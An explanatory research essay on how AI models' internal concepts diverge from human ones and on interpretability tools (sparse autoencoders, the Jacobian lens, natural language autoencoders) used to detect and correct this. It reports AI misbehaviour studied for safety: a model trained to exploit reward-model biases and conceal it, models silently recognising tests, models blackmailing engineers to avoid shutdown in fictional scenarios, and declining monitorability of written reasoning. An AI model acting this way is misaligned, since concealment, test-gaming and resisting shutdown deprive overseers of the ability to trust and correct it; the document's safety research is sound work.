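*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes to meet the challenge with a predictor that uses one language for both the things it observes and the hidden causes it infers. The language would have one form for statements of fact and another for things a person would say. Developers could then ask "Is the diamond there?" without getting the answer to "What would a person say about the diamond?" This directly addresses the confusion between the two reporters. But according to the paper, some internal representations might contain beliefs that the language can't express. A very alien predictor would presumably have more of them.

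A version of the same problem arises whenever people rate a language model's answers. A model that gives the raters' view will score as well as one that gives its own best estimate when the raters are right, and better when they are wrong.

### Would a capable model share human concepts?

*core assumptions of elk* points out that the diamond story allows the predictor to be as alien as you like, but still assumes that it "knows" about the diamond and that this knowledge is useful to it. That means the predictor's concepts overlap with ours at least there. Without any overlap, there would be no natural difference between a translator and a simulator, and the problem would have no solution.

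The natural abstraction hypothesis, which alignment researcher John Wentworth has done much to develop, concerns how much overlap to expect between human concepts and a model's. In his version, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into the internal concepts of a powerful AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) suggests that this hypothesis accounts for most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

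Wentworth writes that if the hypothesis were false, an AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. An AI that cared about keeping "humans" around would be preserving some category of its own, and it might replace us with something that fit the category and used fewer resources. Interpretability researchers would find only loose correlations, even with perfect tools. Wentworth would think a 99% chance of doom reasonable in that world, but he puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10% to 20%.

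In a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI doesn't have thoughts built from the concepts people use, and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His 2024 reply to Wentworth's post was much milder. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected more divergence in concepts to do with possible actions, and most of all in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". An AI with nothing like human effort might have no such category, or might have several that sort things according to which methods work on them. He thinks human values and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, both depend heavily on concepts of this kind.

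One response in the discussion was that an AI would need to represent people's values however it worked internally, because it has to predict people and their behaviour depends on their values. This argument is especially strong for language models, which train on human writing, in which people often explain what they value and what they find hard.

The evidence so far fits the milder view better than the stronger one. Models match people fairly well on everyday objects, and Mythos 5 applied the concept of harm correctly when asked to. Agreement between models, which the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, is weaker evidence because it needn't extend to people. But most of the studies cover common nouns, and Yudkowsky now thinks the problem lies in concepts that hardly anyone has tested.

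*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an advanced AI's concepts of dogs and tables will probably stay close to ours, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people use. Its concepts are more likely to diverge in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones and an AI that overtook them would probably continue. It might also invent concepts for special purposes, as people invented "pawn" for chess. Interpretability tools built around human concepts could then stop working just as the system became more capable than its overseers.

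### When to correct a divergence

Yudkowsky raised a separate concern in the same exchange, and guessed that it explained more of the disagreement. Even if an AI's concept matches what its builders intend, current training methods may not reliably make the AI pursue it. Wentworth agreed that they probably won't. This is the main objection to treating alignment as a matter of shared concepts. A swindler can understand trust and still abuse it, and Mythos 5 could identify its target as a real person. Closing the gap between a model's concepts and ours would make its behaviour easier to specify and check, but wouldn't give the model good aims.

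The opposite objection is that unfamiliar internals are often harmless. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white, and still plays legal moves. People rely on many things that don't work as they imagine, including other people. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Wentworth's post, asked whether two people whose concepts differ slightly would pose the same danger to each other if one were powerful enough. The difference between people and models here is presumably one of degree. People have similar brains and long experience of each other's misunderstandings, and they don't act in millions of places at once, as a model can.

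So a divergence doesn't call for correction merely because it exists. It does when it changes what the model does in situations that are likely to arise, the consequences are serious, and tests or outside safeguards wouldn't reliably catch the problem in time. Applied to some of the cases so far, these conditions give different answers:

| Divergence | Effect on behaviour | Does the model need correcting? |
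|---|---|---|
| Looking up brackets instead of counting depth | None that a user would notice | No |
| Sorting Othello discs by player instead of colour | None; it misled researchers | No, the researchers needed different labels |
| Taxi models that fail after detours | Impossible routes | Yes, if anyone is to rely on the routes |
| Negative associations with a dialect | Unfair judgements about people | Yes |
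| Knowing that a target is real but attacking anyway | Attacks on bystanders | Yes, and it needs outside restrictions too |

Sometimes it is easier to change people's expectations than to change the model. If users wrongly assume that a model can do all of calculus, an interface that shows where the model fails may help as much as more training. Vafa and colleagues suggest work of this kind. When the danger is severe, correcting the model alone isn't enough. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that a test environment should prevent harm even if the model attempts it.

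The conditions are hardest to apply in the situation that ELK describes, where people can't tell whether the model's behaviour is good because they can't see what it has done. In that situation, a lack of visible failures is poor evidence that a divergence is harmless. Developers would need a way to examine what the model represents without relying on its answers.

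## How can divergence be detected?

The simplest way to find out how a model does something is to ask it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared one such explanation with what the model had actually computed. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the standard school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

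### How the model added 36 and 59

To trace the calculation, the researchers replaced parts of the network with a substitute built from features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of input. They then worked out how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

The trace had two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer. It added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and got something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Nothing in the trace corresponded to carrying a one.

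The mismatch probably wasn't deception. The model's training text contains many explanations of how to carry the one, so it can easily produce another. Its method of adding developed separately because it lowered the loss on sums. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. The trace is imperfect evidence because the substitute only approximates the original network and could miss part of the calculation. But the two paths are enough to produce the answer, and the model's explanation mentioned neither.

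### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more geometric method in three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They ran one of them, GPT-J, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for regularities in its activations. Some patterns repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and another part of the activations grew roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the activations for a number *a* as

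$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

where *C* is a fitted matrix and the periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair of cosine and sine puts the number on a dial that makes one full turn every *T* numbers. On the dial with period 10, for example, all numbers that end in the same digit are at the same point. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles:

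| Period of the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

On the dial with period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with period 10, they are 36° apart. The period-100 dial is therefore suited to estimating the size of the answer, and the period-10 dial to finding the last digit. This fits Anthropic's two paths fairly well, although the models were different.

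To test whether GPT-J used the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 59. They replaced its activations for that number with those the formula gives for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for activations copied from a real run and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the activations that also used nine numbers. A formula fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no meaningful effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the original formula's result.

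The formula did worse than the general-purpose summary on three of five other tasks, including division and multiplication, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too. GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums wrong, but the experiments used only sums that the model got right, so they provide little evidence about its mistakes.

Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that such models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic and instead use a "bag of heuristics", in which particular neurons each apply a simple rule. For example, a hypothetical neuron might raise the score of every answer between 90 and 100 when both numbers are in certain ranges. Many such rules overlap, and the right answer gets the highest total score.

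The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but together with neurons for the other nine digits it could form a dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark did find that their formula could describe the inputs of individual neurons. None of the accounts includes carrying a one, so the school method is the wrong description under all of them. But researchers still disagree about which description is right, even though the rules of addition are well known.

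### Probes and untrained networks

A probe can only find the property a researcher trains it to find, and the model may not use that property, as with the depth of the brackets. A probe can also give a convincing result for a network that has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Standard analyses at the time often didn't correct for testing so many spots, some of which will seem to respond by chance. Meloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

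Suppose a researcher probes each of 40 layers for 20 properties and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Even if the network encodes none of the properties, about 40 of the 800 probes will appear to succeed.

A probe's result can be correct and still mislead, because even an untrained network turns different words into different activations. A probe for the past tense could therefore succeed just by recognizing words such as "walked" and "said". Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of its accuracy comes from the text alone. The chess study lacked this control. Meloux and colleagues recommend comparing every explanation with explicit alternatives of this kind and reporting how uncertain the explanation is.

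Researchers can test for divergence without a probe by fine-tuning a model on random labels for the states of a game, or by comparing the model's table of distances between items with a human one. These tests can show that a model groups things unexpectedly, but they give only limited clues about what grouping it uses instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the properties beforehand. It is a small network that rewrites an activation *h* as a combination of features and then tries to rebuild *h* from them:

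$$f=\max(0,\,W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

$$\text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. In an invented example, an activation of 4,000 numbers might become a list of 50,000 features, with only 60 active. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name. Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o this way, without having to guess beforehand that fine-tuning on insecure code would involve it.

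But the rebuilt activation leaves a lot out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one at a single layer typically makes the model's predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers could easily overlook this because the loss rises only a little. But the last small reductions in loss take the most computing power, and, as we saw with rare distinctions, they may depend on structure that matters only occasionally.

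Practical tests of sparse autoencoders were also disappointing. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than sparse autoencoder features did. By December, the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and towards methods that help with specific safety problems, a change Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

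The extra network may not be necessary either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons can explain its behaviour with as few parts as the learned features can.

Researchers are still developing sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them valuable and presents a new variety. But someone has to work out what each feature means, which takes a good deal of interpretation. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce words directly.

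### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

Nudging an activation slightly changes everything the model computes afterwards. For a small nudge, the change in the final layer is roughly proportional to it, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix gives the proportions. These depend on the text, so the researchers average them over all positions in 1,000 texts:

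$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *t* is the position of the activation at layer ℓ, *t*′ is the same position or any later one, and W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn final activations into token scores. The averaging picks out words that the model is generally disposed to produce, whatever a particular text leads it to write.

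Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, introduces the idea with a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The open model Qwen answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps, so it must get from webs to spiders somewhere in its activations. The lens is meant to reveal such steps. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Claude wrote only the count, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output, as well as words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

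The lens has also been useful in audits. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously when it had not before. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Neel Nanda's outside commentary on the work includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

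The word list has large gaps, though. The basic lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Most of what the model represents also lies outside the part the lens picks out. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens could therefore completely miss a divergence in the automatic processing.

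In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a revision called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. They found that some text positions give very noisy results, which distort the average. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It still produces a list of words, but it filters out spurious ones and uses an improved way of calculating the matrices. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, though they present the work as preliminary.

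### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had presented a method in May that writes whole paragraphs. It uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

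$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim\text{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and *z* is the description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the descriptions turned into gibberish. The researchers prevent this by first training both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of ordinary texts, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. A finished pair scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

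The method's best result so far may be its explanation of why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as really being a Russian speaker, long before it replied and on very thin evidence. This led the researchers to suspect bad training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for this representation.

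In another case, similar to the addition example, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on that answer, and a separate trace of its features supported this.

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, the researchers can also edit a description and test its effect. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and so on, then added the resulting difference in reconstructed activations to the model's own activations. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something that affected the output, but not the whole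 plan.

#### Audits

The researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had deliberately given a hidden aim. Its training included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model had learned to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to investigate the model and find the root cause, which was that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

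Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the cause without access to the training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders did no better than agents without them. The sparse autoencoders' features revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected those habits. The natural language autoencoder's results depended heavily on the layer it described, and descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. This autoencoder also started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained some information about the invented documents.

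The method can also help show whether a model recognises a test without saying so. This matters when interpreting a model's good behaviour in tests, such as that of the newer Claude models in the replayed attack. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as it should if the measure works.

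The rates themselves mean little, because with 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm in one description out of 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. The researchers regard the measure as useful only for comparisons. It also missed cases. In one test, suspicion of an evaluation appeared more often in the model's writing than in the descriptions, and even descriptions taken right next to such a remark didn't reflect it.

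Asking the model afterwards would take fewer resources, but the researchers point out two disadvantages. The model can reread the whole text and detect something it missed the first time, and it may not answer honestly. The verbalizer receives only one activation and has no incentive to hide anything in it.

#### Errors

The verbalizer's descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean history, for example, it named a historical source that the text didn't mention. General statements about the theme are more often true than specific ones, and statements that recur at several points in the text are more likely to be true. These patterns come from statements about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether they also hold for statements about what the model believes or intends, which people most want to rely on.

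Another risk is that the verbalizer, a capable language model, infers something the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is too simple to do much of that. The descriptions also don't show how a model combines its representations or what algorithm it follows, so they probably wouldn't reveal the dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

The method is also impractical for covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens.

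### Neurons or directions?

All of these methods depend on an assumption about which parts of a model are meaningful on their own. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

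In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who helped establish the earlier view, now estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are still unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable.

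Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This sequence makes sense, and Cammarata counts such offshoots as related, but nobody would have listed the combination among the concepts they expected to find. So even if most neurons are easy to understand, their categories may not be human ones. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, including how much weight to give weak activations.

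In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supported the general idea with a different measure, which considered what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

One neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the output "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output in both cases. A neuron could help with many unrelated tasks on different occasions and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time, so the 1% is not a stricter version of Cammarata's 90%.

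A model may be hard to understand even if its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that a model's predictions depend mainly on a small share of its neurons at each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the loss to rise by 2.9% in each. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons per token than the smallest (21.5% versus 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons. Someone trying to understand a single prediction therefore has many more neurons to read in the larger model.

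Neurons have practical uses and need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Many other methods look for directions in activation space. Researchers often assume that moving further along a direction means more of the concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a counterexample to each assumption. Hewitt trained a single vector *v* that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on its strength:

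$$h \rightarrow h+\alpha_i v,\qquad i=1,2,3,4$$

Hewitt trained a vector that has one effect at one strength, for example making the model write negative responses, and an entirely different effect at another. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produce one behaviour alone but together produce an unrelated third behaviour when added.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave oddly, and the model may never produce anything like them itself. Hewitt makes the fair reply that nobody has a good definition of a natural vector, and that vectors found by the usual methods are odd too. Still, the experiments show only what a model can be made to do, not that it stores its own concepts this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

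Researchers looking for divergence should distrust labels outside the range in which someone has tested them. If a researcher adds a direction at one strength and the model becomes reckless, calling it the "recklessness" direction implies that it will have the same effect at all other strengths and in combination with other directions, which might not be true. This is consistent with the results on neurons, because a neuron may add the same concept whenever it is active in normal use, even if the model responds differently to artificial vectors.

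### Concepts without words

Nearly all these tools express their results in human words at some point. A researcher names a property before training a probe, or names a feature after finding it. The Jacobian lens ranks tokens, and a natural language autoencoder writes sentences. This is often not a problem for other uses, but it makes unfamiliar concepts harder to find. If a model has a concept that people have no word for, the tools may replace it with the nearest familiar one.

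Suppose a model has a single category for anything somebody will check later, including exam answers, code with automatic tests and tax returns. A word-based tool might show "exam" for the first, "test" for the second and "audit" for the third. Each word would be reasonable, but a researcher would see three ordinary concepts and miss the one that connects them. That could matter because fine-tuning the model on exam answers might change how it fills in tax returns.

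Natural language autoencoders have an advantage in detecting divergence because they can describe an idea in several words. Their training also avoids part of the problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", where a reporter can succeed by giving the answers that people would believe. A verbalizer's reward depends on how well the activation can be reconstructed from its description, so leaving out a strange but important part of the activation lowers the reward.

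However, a description could convey the strange part through ordinary words that mean something else to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information wasn't in the exact wording. But if "exam" had come to stand for "anything that will be checked", that meaning would survive translation into French. Some of the false statements might work this way, because removing false statements related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones.

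The reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8 also mean that the descriptions miss 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. Much of this may be unimportant detail, but it could also include a concept that is hard to put into words. The researchers mention that a model with a hidden trigger for some behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

Researchers can find structures that have no everyday name, as the work on addition shows. No ordinary word means "position on a dial with period 10", and no tool produced that phrase. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for repetition in the numbers, wrote the pattern they found as a formula, and tested it by replacing activations. None of these steps requires the structure to have a name. They were easier here because researchers already knew how numbers relate to one another, and repetition was a natural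 thing to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of patterns to try for concepts such as effort or harm.

### How far laboratories rely on these tools

Laboratories use the tools mainly for investigation, and increasingly for monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has turned from trying to fully explain how networks work to research that should help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

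That level of trust seems right for tools with the errors described above. In an investigation, researchers can check a description against training data or a second method, as they did with the Russian replies, so a false one only wastes some time. A monitor has to classify each case as it happens, usually without such a check.

The usual alternative is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less informative. Models write out intermediate steps partly because they can't do a long calculation all at once. As they become more capable, they can do more of the calculation in their activations, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added two numbers without writing anything down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning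 of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

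## How can divergence be corrected?

Some methods of correction change what a model's representations distinguish or how they group things, while others leave the representations mostly as they were and change the behaviour that depends on them. The taxi models trained on shortest routes would need the first kind, because they would need a better map to cope with detours. Claude Mythos 5 could already tell that the software maintainer was a real person, so a correction would have to make that knowledge affect its actions.

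### Changing the objective

Ordinary pretraining accepts only one token as right at each position. When the next word of a text is "placed", the loss depends only on the probability of "placed", so a model gets no credit for expecting "put" or "attached". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, trained models with a loss that accepts any word with the same meaning in context:

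$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}=-\ln\sum_{t\in T^*}p(t\mid S)$$

Here *S* is the text so far and *T*\* is the set of acceptable words, including the original one. In an invented example, a model gives the original word, "placed", a probability of 0.2, and its synonyms "put" and "attached" 0.15 each. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and the concept loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Ordinary training raises the score of "placed" and lowers the scores of the two synonyms, while concept training raises all three.

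To find synonyms for each noun, verb or adjective that is a single token, the researchers took the model's 100 most probable words at that position. They kept up to ten whose activations resembled those of the original word, or that an instruction-tuned version of the model picked as synonyms. They then fine-tuned nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on about two million tokens.

The concept-trained models agreed more closely with people's ratings of sentence similarity than models given ordinary training on the same text. Replacing the synonyms with random words didn't produce the same gain, and neither did ordinary training on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in. The concept-trained models also did better on science questions, but not on tests of common sense. Their overall perplexity was 1 to 2 points worse than that of the models given ordinary training, though about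 the same as before any fine-tuning.

This training changed the models' representations, at least in the final layer, where Zhang and colleagues measured them. It is less clear that the models learned new relations between words. The gain was about as large when the researchers applied the concept loss to only one word in each passage, and it barely shrank when they used only a quarter of the training text. We would expect this if the models already had most of these relations and the training made them show up in the final layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues had found that a model's neurons can match human ratings well even when its final-layer activations don't.

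A model that supplies its own synonyms for concept training can't easily learn a human distinction it lacks. If it treated "slim" and "scrawny" as interchangeable, the training would reward it for doing so. The researchers warn that the method could amplify stereotypes in this way.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues started from human judgements instead. They studied vision models, which often capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, but organise broad categories poorly. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

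People had looked at sets of three pictures and picked the odd one out. The researchers adjusted the representations of one large vision model with a linear map so that its choices and uncertainty resembled people's. This model, the teacher, then judged far more new sets of photographs than anyone could practically have shown to people. The researchers fine-tuned other vision models to match the teacher's judgments.

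For each set, the teacher gives every pair of pictures a probability of being the most similar pair. Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a fern (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Teacher (p) | Model before training (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Dog and fern | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The loss is the KL divergence between the two columns, the sum of p ln(p/q), which is 0.58 here. Reducing it moves the lizard's representation towards the dog's and away from the fern's. A second term in the loss penalises large changes to the weights, to preserve the fine distinctions the model already makes.

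On sets that mix broad categories, where guessing would score 33%, the models' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. One person agrees with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The models could exceed that because they learned to predict the majority's choice. For distinctions within a category, agreement rose from 46–63% to 59–63%.

This method changes the latent structure. Photographs from the same category moved closer together, those from very different categories moved apart, and the lizards joined the other animals. The new structure also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when the models had to classify images after seeing one labelled example of each class.

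Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that similarity depends on context, which their training method ignores. For example, a lizard and a fern belong together if the question is what lives in a forest. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem. People and cultures also differ in how they group things, and human judgements contain mistakes that models shouldn't copy. The researchers expect language models to have a similar weakness, because predicting the next token mostly means choosing between a few likely words.

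Changes to a network's design can also alter what it learns, as the orbit predictors showed when they received coordinates as plain numbers.

### Changing behaviour after pretraining

Most corrections happen in the later stages of training, when developers reward the replies they want. An older experiment on a small model shows unusually clearly what such training can leave behind. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium to prefer harmless continuations of a text to toxic ones, then compared its weights before and after.

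Part of each layer in such a model works roughly like this:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The layer compares the activation *x* with each of many keys *k*. The function σ keeps positive matches and brings negative ones close to zero. The better the match, the more of the corresponding value vector *v* the layer adds. Each value vector makes certain words more probable, and Lee and colleagues found some that promoted swear words and insults.

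Preference training cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but it barely changed the weights and did not remove the toxic vectors. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted *x* so that it matched the toxic keys less well. With invented numbers, if a match fell from 3 to 0.2, the layer would add almost none of the toxic vector.

To undo the training, the researchers multiplied just seven of the keys by ten, which in the example would raise the match from 0.2 to 2. The model's toxicity score went back up to 0.458. This shows that the toxic vectors still worked. It doesn't show that nothing else had changed, because multiplying these keys would probably make any model that has them more toxic. The training had changed the model's behaviour but left most of the structure behind it in place.

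GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning*, also from 2024, likewise found that three common methods of safety training change a model only minimally. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the training objective includes a term that discourages large changes from the original model. Developers include this term to preserve everything else the model has learned.

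Leaving the structure in place can be useful. A model must be able to represent insults to recognise one in a user's message or help moderate a forum. But while the structure remains, a small change to the weights or an unusual prompt may bring the old behaviour back.

#### Training for good character

Training a model on good behaviour in a few areas might make it broadly better, since training on insecure code can make it broadly malicious. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They trained a model with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to reward beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted when people or programs tried to push it into bad behaviour.

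The spread to new areas suggests that the training strengthened something the model uses widely, as the persona account would predict. But these results only describe behaviour, so the model may have changed how it represents good conduct, or it may have learned a bypass that works widely, like GPT-2's.

Anthropic's approach relies more on explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem from earlier safety tests, in which AI models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Part of the training used invented documents describing Claude's values and principles, together with short stories about AI characters who behave admirably. According to a summary of the work, *Anthropic Teaching Claude Why* (2026), this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the texts were unrelated to the test. The rate was still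 falling as the researchers added more data.

One proposed explanation is that the texts change the probabilities the model assigns to different kinds of AI characters. In the earlier example, two flawed replies raised the probability of a saboteur from 0.01 to 0.94. If training on better stories had lowered the starting probability to 0.001, the same two replies would raise it only to 0.62. On this account, the training makes the saboteur less likely but doesn't remove it from the model's set of characters.

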